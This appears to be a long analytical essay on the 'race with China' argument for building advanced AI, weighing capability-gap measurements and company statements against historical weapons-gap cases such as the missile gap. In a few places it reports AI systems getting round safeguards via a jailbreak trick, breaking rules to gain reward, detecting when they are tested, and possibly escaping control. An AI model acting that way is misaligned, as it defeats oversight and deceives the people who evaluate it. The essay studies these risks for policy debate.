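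Outsiders know far more about Chinese AI than the Allies knew about German physics or the Americans knew about Soviet germ laboratories. Chinese companies publish many of their best models as open-weight systems, which anyone can download and test.

### A hostile state must not lead

In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He thinks that within a few years AI may be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and that millions of copies could work at once, like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".

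His company, Anthropic, set out the case in *2028* (May 2026). Dictators have always needed people to watch and arrest others, and powerful AI might remove that limit. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and police ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and its army buys commercial Chinese models. The company also argued that a close race would make AI less safe everywhere, because firms would rush out new models and governments would be afraid to regulate. Only three of the thirteen top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

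The point about a close race is a reason to want a wide lead even if China's leaders never attack anyone. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the measures it wants, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

Other companies make similar arguments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says democracies must develop AGI first, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against restrictions on training with copyrighted material. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-signed the announcement, which said "democracies should lead in AI development". American officials have also argued this way. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

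*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the opposing view, that the US–China race began as a fiction. On this view, the real race is between American companies, and the people who make the stronger claims about a race with China are almost all Western, many of whom profit from those claims. Their profit is a reason to check the claims, but it does not make them false.

### A careful company must stay at the frontier

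The feared rival can also be another company. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. In the constitution it published for its models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier.

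Defenders of this argument say that a careful company can find dangers early, show that safeguards are affordable, and speak to governments with authority. Amodei says that Anthropic has pushed hard for limits on chip exports and for modest regulation, though policymakers in Washington have largely rejected both. He is encouraged that some companies have said they will accept real costs to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. Nobody can say how AI would have developed without such companies. But so far, people who wanted a more trustworthy developer have repeatedly added another competitor to the race.

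### Somebody will build it anyway

Amodei also argues that the technology is close to inevitable because its basic recipe of enough data and computing power is simple. "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," he wrote.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had said something similar in May 2023, when he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. "Excuse" is the right word, because the fact that others will build something may be a reason to think refusing is futile, but it is not a reason to build. Amodei has to get that reason from one of the other two arguments, and he uses both.

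### Researchers who object

More than 30,000 people eventually signed a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading company agreed. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, asked for the right to warn the public about risks without losing their jobs or their money, but they did not ask anyone to stop the work.

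The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had also left OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that a race to AGI was "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He pointed out that even if one laboratory wants to act responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up. Anthropic makes the same observation but concludes that it should be in the race.

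The people who resign and explain themselves are a small and unusual group. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader one, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 35% said they would be most optimistic about the future if AI progressed more slowly than it was, 27% if it kept the same speed and 38% if it went faster. The survey is now three years old, only about 15% of the people invited replied, and most respondents did not work for the companies in the race. The question also did not mention China. Still, the results show that researchers did not agree on whether slowing down would be wise or foolish.

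### How far behind the Chinese models are

Testers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how old an American model is when a Chinese one matches it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that newer Chinese model about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier than GLM-5.2. The gap was four months for cyberattack skills.

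The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar trend in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The two Chinese models matched closed American-style systems from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

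| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Caixin Global | Top American and Chinese models, Stanford's 2026 index | 2.7% |
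| China Daily | Top American and Chinese models, October 2026 | Around 3% |

The two kinds of figure can both be right, because a percentage depends heavily on the test, and easy tests can hide differences between models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on school competition mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 97.7%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another computer language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. CAISI designed the harder test itself and works for one of the competing governments, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reproduced some of the developer's results to check its set-up.

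The gap between American and Chinese models may be widening again. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that a Chinese model released in July was well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks. In late November, Ahmed reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) that American export controls and a crackdown on copying could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Most of these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, so the American lead may be longer inside the laboratories than in products.

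### What China is trying to do

A rival that can nearly match the leader may still have different goals. Anthropic describes China's leaders as highly motivated to make the country the leading AI power, and says they have spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some Chinese developers have aimed higher. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI and that China could not remain a follower forever. He said his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and described superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate aim.

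Beijing's main AI policy, known as AI+, aims to spread existing AI through the economy rather than to sprint for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether either government has been racing consistently, since Washington has let Nvidia sell some advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. American work on the hydrogen bomb put similar pressure on Soviet physicists.

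Measurements make it reasonable to believe that Chinese companies could build very powerful AI within a year of American companies. It is much less certain that China's leaders are racing to dominate the world with it. Company founders' statements may be partly meant to impress investors and officials, and outsiders do not know what the leadership says in private.

### Whether a lead would protect anyone

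Amodei proposes slowing authoritarian states for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking machines, so that democracies could use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. He doubts the delay could last longer, because China would eventually make its own chips.

The size of the lead affects how much time companies can spend on safety without losing it. If American companies are 18 months ahead, they can spend six months on extra safety work and still be a year ahead. If they are six months ahead, as CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.2 suggests, the same work uses up the whole lead. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible by 2028, but only if the government ends Chinese laboratories' access to smuggled or overseas American chips and their use of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The forecast it cites, that Huawei will produce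 only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, makes a wider lead plausible.

There is some evidence that even a short lead helps, and the best concrete case is Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Because an American company built it first, defenders could use it early, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. But if the pattern the British institute measured holds, defenders would have only four to seven months before anyone could download a model with comparable skills.

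A lead in AI reduces the risk of the leader's own AI going wrong, which Amodei takes seriously, only if somebody uses that lead to work on safety. One American company that slowed down alone would mostly fall behind the others, so Amodei proposes common rules for companies in the democracies. But the three policies Anthropic recommends in *2028* are tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and exports of American AI. These would widen the lead or spread its benefits, but would not require anyone to use it for safety.

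Critics also think that pursuing a lead could increase the danger. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and lead to escalation. *Against racing to AGI* doubts that winning would let a country dominate the losers, and argues that racing raises the risk of nuclear instability and leaves less time for safety research. A country with nuclear weapons is not helpless just because its AI is a year behind. Amodei replies that nobody knows whether nuclear deterrence would survive powerful AI. He is right, but that uncertainty also gives China a reason to fear an American lead.

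*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, compares Anthropic's beliefs to religious dogma that ignores contrary evidence. That is too harsh, since Anthropic's paper does answer one common objection, that export controls will push China to make its own chips faster. But the paper does not discuss how Beijing might react to an American attempt to lock in a two-year advantage.

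### Whether one company's absence would matter

If others would build AI nearly as fast without it, one company adds little to the pace, and one researcher adds even less. The number of competitors gives this some support. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so the pace would change little if one Chinese firm withdrew. If one of the three American companies withdrew, the other two would probably hire its staff and take over its customers. No one has measured how much either withdrawal would change the pace.

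Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier partly by distillation, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models. If so, the American companies that fear China most are helping it to catch up, and Chinese laboratories would not "simply keep going" at the same speed if they had no better models to copy. Anthropic wants to stop the copying, which would solve the problem if it worked.

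The careful-company argument also requires a developer to have a small effect on how fast AI advances and a large effect on its safety. Hans Bethe defended his hydrogen bomb work in much the same way, and the two claims are compatible. But Amodei also says that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and is substantially speeding up its work on the next models. Competitors who see those models may feel pressed to respond.

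### What would make a developer stop

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it instead. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise does not cover what OpenAI would do if the danger from its own work became too great.

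The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, in September 2023, required a temporary pause in training if its models outgrew its safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that the company had dropped this commitment in a new version. It would now consider delaying only if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. The company justified the change with a form of the race argument, which had first been a reason to start building AI. It reasoned that the world could be less safe if a careful developer paused while less careful ones went on.

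Amodei had written a month earlier that it is easy to draw lines that later turn out to be silly, and many early rules about AI fit that description. He also thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger government action will one day be right, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He does not say what that evidence would be.

Anthropic warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". The scientists who built the bomb out of fear of Germany could tell that their original reason had lapsed when Germany surrendered. If the contest with China is permanent, AI researchers will have no comparable event to show them that theirs has.

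### The talks of 2026

Amodei wrote in January that he did not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, because the technology was so valuable and there was no way to enforce a halt. That autumn the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at two summits, but neither side proposed stopping.

*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety when they met in Washington on 25 September. The White House also said they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. But the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new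 AI developments". Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI where it was, while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the meeting. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. China's government said afterwards that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

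The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement. He said that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

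The summits do not show that China would accept real limits. A country that is behind loses little by calling for cooperation, and would gain from a slowdown that let it catch up. But the summits also do not support the assumption that China is the only obstacle. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported from the November meeting that the American president rejected global rules. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence even without trust or goodwill. Neither government has made an offer that would test this.

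## How far the weapons cases can predict the fate of AI race arguments

Twice in the twentieth century, American experts persuaded their government to build weapons in a hurry because they believed a hostile power was ahead, and both times they were wrong. Some people who worry about AI fear that a race with China could be a third such mistake. The best-known version of this argument is *Are you really in a race?*, which Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published on an online forum in 2022.

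### Belfield's argument

Belfield studies what he calls sprints, projects that take about 0.4% of a country's economic output in their most expensive year, as the Manhattan Project did. For the United States in 2022, that would have meant about $84 billion a year. His first example is the Manhattan Project, which physicists urged on the government because they feared a German bomb. His second is the American build-up of intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads. In the late 1950s defence experts feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but in 1961 they learned that the United States was ahead.

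Belfield argues that because neither rival was sprinting, the American effort mainly brought the danger closer. He estimates that it hastened the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years. If nobody had built an atomic bomb until the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, governments might have found it easier to agree on international control, though Belfield admits that this is conjecture.

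Belfield then imagines AI researchers who come to believe in an "AGI gap" because they think a dangerous opponent has more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, and who call for a sprint. If the opponent is not sprinting, the researchers will have rushed a dangerous technology into existence before anyone knows how to make it safe. Belfield has three pieces of advice for them.

- Make sure you are in a race. Nobody should back a sprint without being highly confident that the rival has begun one. Researchers who stop publishing, government spending, and the location and use of computing power would all be evidence.
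- Be careful about secrecy. It kept Joseph Rotblat's colleagues from learning why he left Los Alamos, and it kept the 1961 missile estimate within a small circle.
- Do not give up your power as an expert too easily. Both sprints needed experts to argue for them and then to do the work.

One reader, Rohin, objected that the physicists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that he was thinking of people who join a race because it looks unstoppable, or who stay after learning that there is no rival. His third piece of advice is therefore about the contribution premise. A scientist may be right that his refusal alone would change nothing, even though a collective refusal by his profession could change the outcome.

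### The missile gap and Daniel Ellsberg

The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. American missile tests failed in June and December. In November a panel of presidential advisers warned of the missile gap in the Gaither Report. The danger was that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

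Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. As a schoolboy in 1944, he had written an essay against nuclear weapons. In the memoir that Belfield draws on, he recalls that he worked seventy-hour weeks to prevent a Soviet surprise attack, and that he did not join RAND's pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. Secret estimates had predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. In 1961, Ellsberg writes, he learned that it had four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. He concluded that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe, "unintentionally, yet inexcusably".

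The declassified estimate, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), puts the number of Soviet launchers able to hit the United States at 10 to 25, more than four. Belfield dates the news to June 1961, but the sharp downward revision came in this estimate, which *Proyecto Corona*, a collection of documents on American spy satellites, dates to 21 September. Four may still be close to the truth, since the analysts allowed that there might be only a few launchers at the test range and one other site, perhaps Plesetsk, the site Ellsberg names.

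By either figure, the earlier forecasts were badly wrong. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA had forecast in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the Air Force had forecast 200 and the Army and Navy 50. The Air Force, which had an interest in a large American missile force, dissented from the September estimate and said there were about 50.

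Ellsberg and the intelligence agencies disagreed more seriously about what the small number meant. Ellsberg reasoned that a government which could have built hundreds of missiles, and had not, was not bent on conquest as Hitler had been. The agencies thought Soviet leaders had decided to skip a cumbersome first missile and wait for a better one, but still wanted several hundred as soon as practicable. They forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. A later estimate, since published by the State Department, put the number at 205 to 235 by mid-1964. The build-up came, but several years late. Ellsberg could answer that the Soviet Union was reacting to American missiles, and we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether it was.

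The threat to Europe was also real in 1961. The same September estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO countries.

In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA, former agency analysts Bird and Bird blame the mistaken missile estimates on Soviet secrecy, thin information, biased analysis, the real success of the Soviet tests, and Soviet boasting, such as Khrushchev's claim to be turning out missiles "like sausages". They call the estimates reasonable but erroneous. Their CIA background may incline them to that view, but their evidence supports it for the early years, when the agency had few well-placed informants in the Soviet Union. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane and then the Corona satellites settled the question of Soviet missile strength.

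### What two cases can prove

A commenter named Stefan made the most important objection to *Are you really in a race?*. Belfield had based his lessons on two cases where people overestimated a rival, and had only briefly mentioned the Soviet atomic bomb, where they underestimated one. Stefan wanted a survey of all the relevant cases before anyone drew a general lesson. Belfield agreed, saying that he had not defined the full set of cases and had relied mainly on two books. He said he had never meant to claim that mistaken sprints were the usual outcome. He wanted a "cautionary tale" that machine learning researchers would remember when somebody told them they were in a race.

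Another reader, Christian, suspected hindsight bias. In 1939 it was possible that Hitler would get the bomb first, and Christian thought the scientists were right to act on that possibility. Belfield agreed that their decisions in 1939–42 were defensible, but found it more striking that the work continued after better information arrived, in 1944 and again in 1961.

Christian's point conflicts with Belfield's advice to be highly confident before sprinting, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is sprinting, that its victory would do 100 units of harm, and that sprinting too would prevent this. If a needless sprint does 5 units of harm, sprinting prevents 10 units of expected harm and adds only 4.5, so it is the better choice even though it will be needless nine times out of ten. If a needless sprint does 20 units of harm, sprinting adds 18 units of expected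 harm and is a mistake. Belfield and Christian therefore disagree less about history than about how much harm a needless sprint does. For AI, Belfield thinks the harm could be enormous. And if an AI system might escape its developers' control, a sprint carries that risk even when a rival really is sprinting.

### A table of cases

The table widens Belfield's list to six fears about a rival's weapons.

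| Feared weapon | Who judged the threat | Error | When they learned the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | American and British scientists and officials | Overestimated | December 1944 for senior officials, months later for most scientists |
| Soviet atomic bomb | American intelligence | Underestimated | September 1949, from radioactive dust |
| Soviet ICBMs | American intelligence and RAND | Overestimated | September 1961 in secret, October 1961 in public |
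| German biological weapons | American, British and Canadian officials and biologists | Overestimated | 1945, after Germany's defeat |
| Japanese biological weapons | American and British officials | Underestimated | 1947 for American officials |
| American biological weapons after 1969 | Soviet officials and scientists | Overestimated | December 1991 for the scientists who visited |

People overestimated the rival in four of these six cases, but that doesn't mean a fear about a rival has a two-thirds chance of being exaggerated. Even if the six were a random sample of all such fears, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 96%. They are not a random sample, because historians and essayists write more about surprises than about accurate estimates. Belfield suggests one accurate case, the race to build Dreadnought battleships before the First World War, but few people cite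 it in arguments about AI.

The count also depends on how one divides history into cases. Belfield mentions a "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American estimates put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds and it was actually about thirty. Adding it makes five overestimates in seven cases. The Soviet biological programme belongs in the table twice, because Soviet officials overestimated the American programme while Western governments failed to grasp the size of the Soviet one until Vladimir Pasechnik defected. The hydrogen bomb fits neither column, because in 1949 Lewis Strauss was right that the Soviet Union was working on it but had no good reason to suggest that it might be close to finishing.

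The weapons cases are not independent of one another. American analysts underestimated the Soviet Union before 1949 and overestimated it after Sputnik, and the surprise of 1949 may well have contributed to the later overestimate. The table also omits any secret programme that nobody ever discovered.

The table is more useful for showing how people corrected their errors, which they did by getting access to something physical: captured letters, dust in an air filter, photographs from orbit, dusty laboratories. Better reasoning from the same limited evidence seldom settled the matter. In the four cases where people overestimated a rival, learning the truth did not promptly stop the work. The Manhattan Project went on to Hiroshima, the American missile build-up continued, Detrick stayed open, and a Soviet military office recommended more offensive research after the 1991 visit. One commenter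 said this was because people who have invested heavily in a project find it hard to give up, whatever they learn about the rival.

Two cases are partial exceptions. Bird and Bird write that the 1961 estimate let officials plan weapons purchases more rationally in 1962 and 1963. Another commenter recalled that President Kennedy had cancelled a nuclear-powered aircraft in March 1961, after nearly fifteen years and about $1 billion. Its supporters had also argued that the Soviet Union was ahead, but Kennedy cancelled it because it had little prospect of working.

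### Whether AI is a race at all

Belfield asks whether the rival is racing, while more recent writers ask whether racing would help even if it is. In 2023 Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, wrote in TIME that an arms race normally has a possible winner, but that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Cities may compete to drag the largest wooden horse through their own gates, but that does not make it wise for any of them to bring one in. The comparison assumes that nobody knows what is in the horse, so people who trust current safety methods will find it less troubling.

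People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. They add that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its own country if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give the few people in charge of it more power than elections and courts could check.

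They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, a race by both sides at 1, and holding back while the rival races at 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, say 5, so the government does better by racing whatever the rival does. In a trust dilemma, racing alone is also dangerous, so it is worth only 3. The government should then hold back if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

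Belfield's advice to find out what the rival is doing therefore makes sense only in a trust dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma the answer would not change what a government should do. Frisch and Peierls did not need news from Germany in 1940 because they thought a bomb was worth having whether or not Germany was building one.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against people who hold both assumptions, but weaker against those who expect AI to give a large but not decisive military advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates the claim that AI could give one country a decisive advantage from the claims that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage and that the United States can get it. A person could accept the first claim and doubt the other two.

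In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that some people reason inconsistently about AI. If AI is an ordinary technology, a country that comes second can copy it and catch up. If it is so powerful that coming second would be a disaster, it is also powerful enough to make safety the main concern. He gives little attention to a middle position, in which an AI system finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Such a system could do a lot of damage in a rival's hands within a few months, without being able to escape human control.

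### The case that the race is real

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known argument for racing in June 2024. He thought the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead on extra safety work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that he assumed China would not attack first and that the American government would treat safety as an important goal. The second assumption is weaker, since the paper finds that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

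Believing that the rivalry is real does not settle whether to race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the rivalry just as seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and write that companies are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects". But they warn that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They propose a form of deterrence in which each side could sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate through superintelligence. Two months earlier Wang, then head of Scale AI, had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".

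Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the story of a US–China race for lasting dominance a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, traces how American companies spread that story. The article cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. Altman's warning resembles Szilard's false report of a German chain reaction, though Szilard was not seeking money for a company.

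The article also cites China's five-year plan of March 2026, which promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and notes that the government has not gathered computing power into one project, as a serious state effort would require. On the other side, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment. Published plans are also weak evidence about secret ones. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its germ weapons programme behind a drug company. A secret AI project would need very large data centres, which are harder to hide than fermenters, but a satellite photograph would not show what the computers were doing.

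### Where AI differs from the weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that it is hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that such differences can make the comparison useful, because people can also learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Four differences affect how well the weapons cases predict what will happen to the race justification.

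**AI rivals publish and sell their models.** Outsiders can test Chinese models directly, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes less secrecy so far than in the nuclear race. This makes an illusion as large as the missile gap less likely, at least about released products. But nobody can count AI capability the way the Corona satellites counted launchers, tests are often imprecise, and companies keep their strongest models private. Estimates of what a rival has in its laboratory, or of what it wants, could still be badly wrong.

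**Companies compete as well as states.** When an American AI company names another American company as its rival, the threat premise is plainly true, so Belfield's warning about imaginary rivals does not apply and the hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel. His claim that sprints bring technology forward by years is also harder to apply to AI. He argued that no peacetime government would easily have paid for the atomic bomb, but private investors are paying for AI because they expect to profit. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, well above his $84 billion threshold for a sprint. By that measure the United States is already sprinting, and there is no government decision behind it that anyone could reverse.

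No surrender will end the AI race, just as none could have ended the missile gap, so the missile gap is a better guide here than the Manhattan Project. It ended when officials accepted new measurements that contradicted the old estimates. An AI developer could likewise reconsider whether to keep racing once measurements showed it was ahead, but only if it had said in advance how large a lead would count.

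**With AI, the technology may itself be the danger.** An atomic bomb harms people when someone uses it or when it goes off by accident, and it has no goals of its own. The nearest wartime parallel is the worry that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Belfield lists this among the reasons Germany decided against a bomb, because Heisenberg could not rule it out. American physicists worried about it too, but their calculations convinced them it would not happen. AI researchers have no comparable calculation for a system more capable than its designers. The weapons cases are therefore good evidence of how people misjudge rivals, but very weak evidence of how they misjudge what they are building.

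### What later observers might conclude

The record of the weapons cases suggests what people might later say about the race justification, depending on how events turn out.

| What happens | Closest weapons case | Likely later judgement | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival proves weak | German bomb, missile gap | Reasonable to start, hard to defend continuing | Chinese models fall further behind on private tests; spending stays low; the American lead grows and nobody uses it for safety |
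| The rival proves strong | Soviet hydrogen bomb | The threat was real, but people dispute who provoked whom | The gap closes; Chinese laboratories stop publishing; the state centralises computing power |
| Harm comes from one's own system | None | The remedy failed, whatever the rival did | Models break rules or behave differently under test; developers cut testing to keep up |

If China proves weak, developers will probably find another reason to carry on, as the physicists did in 1945. They already have several, including medicine, profit and competition from other American companies. They will be less able to plead ignorance than most wartime scientists were, because anyone can test the rival's products. The most telling evidence would be the conduct of people who have promised to use a lead for safety. If the American lead grew to two years and every company kept the same pace, the limit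 premise would have failed much as it did after the Strasbourg papers. AI researchers could then expect to feel at least the kind of regret Einstein felt, which depended on learning that the threat was false.

If China turned out to be strong in AI, that would confirm the threat premise but leave the rest of the argument open. The order of events would help show whether American work had sped China up. Stalin ordered the hydrogen bomb built soon after Truman's announcement, which is partly why the cause of his order is still disputed. If China set up a centralised AGI project soon after the United States did, the American project would be a plausible cause. A Chinese project that began several years earlier would support those who had warned about it. Even then, nobody would know whether an American lead had protected anyone unless China tried to use its AI and failed.

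A company would have the least defence if its own system caused harm. It could still say that a careless rival would have done worse, though nobody could check this. The physicists who feared Hitler could truthfully say that they had not known Germany would fail. The heads of the leading AI companies could hardly say they had not known the danger, because they signed the 2023 warning about extinction. Researchers have already found early signs of trouble in the companies' own models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points to systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and to others that can often tell when someone is testing them. The people doing the work can examine these problems for themselves, unlike the size of a rival's programme.
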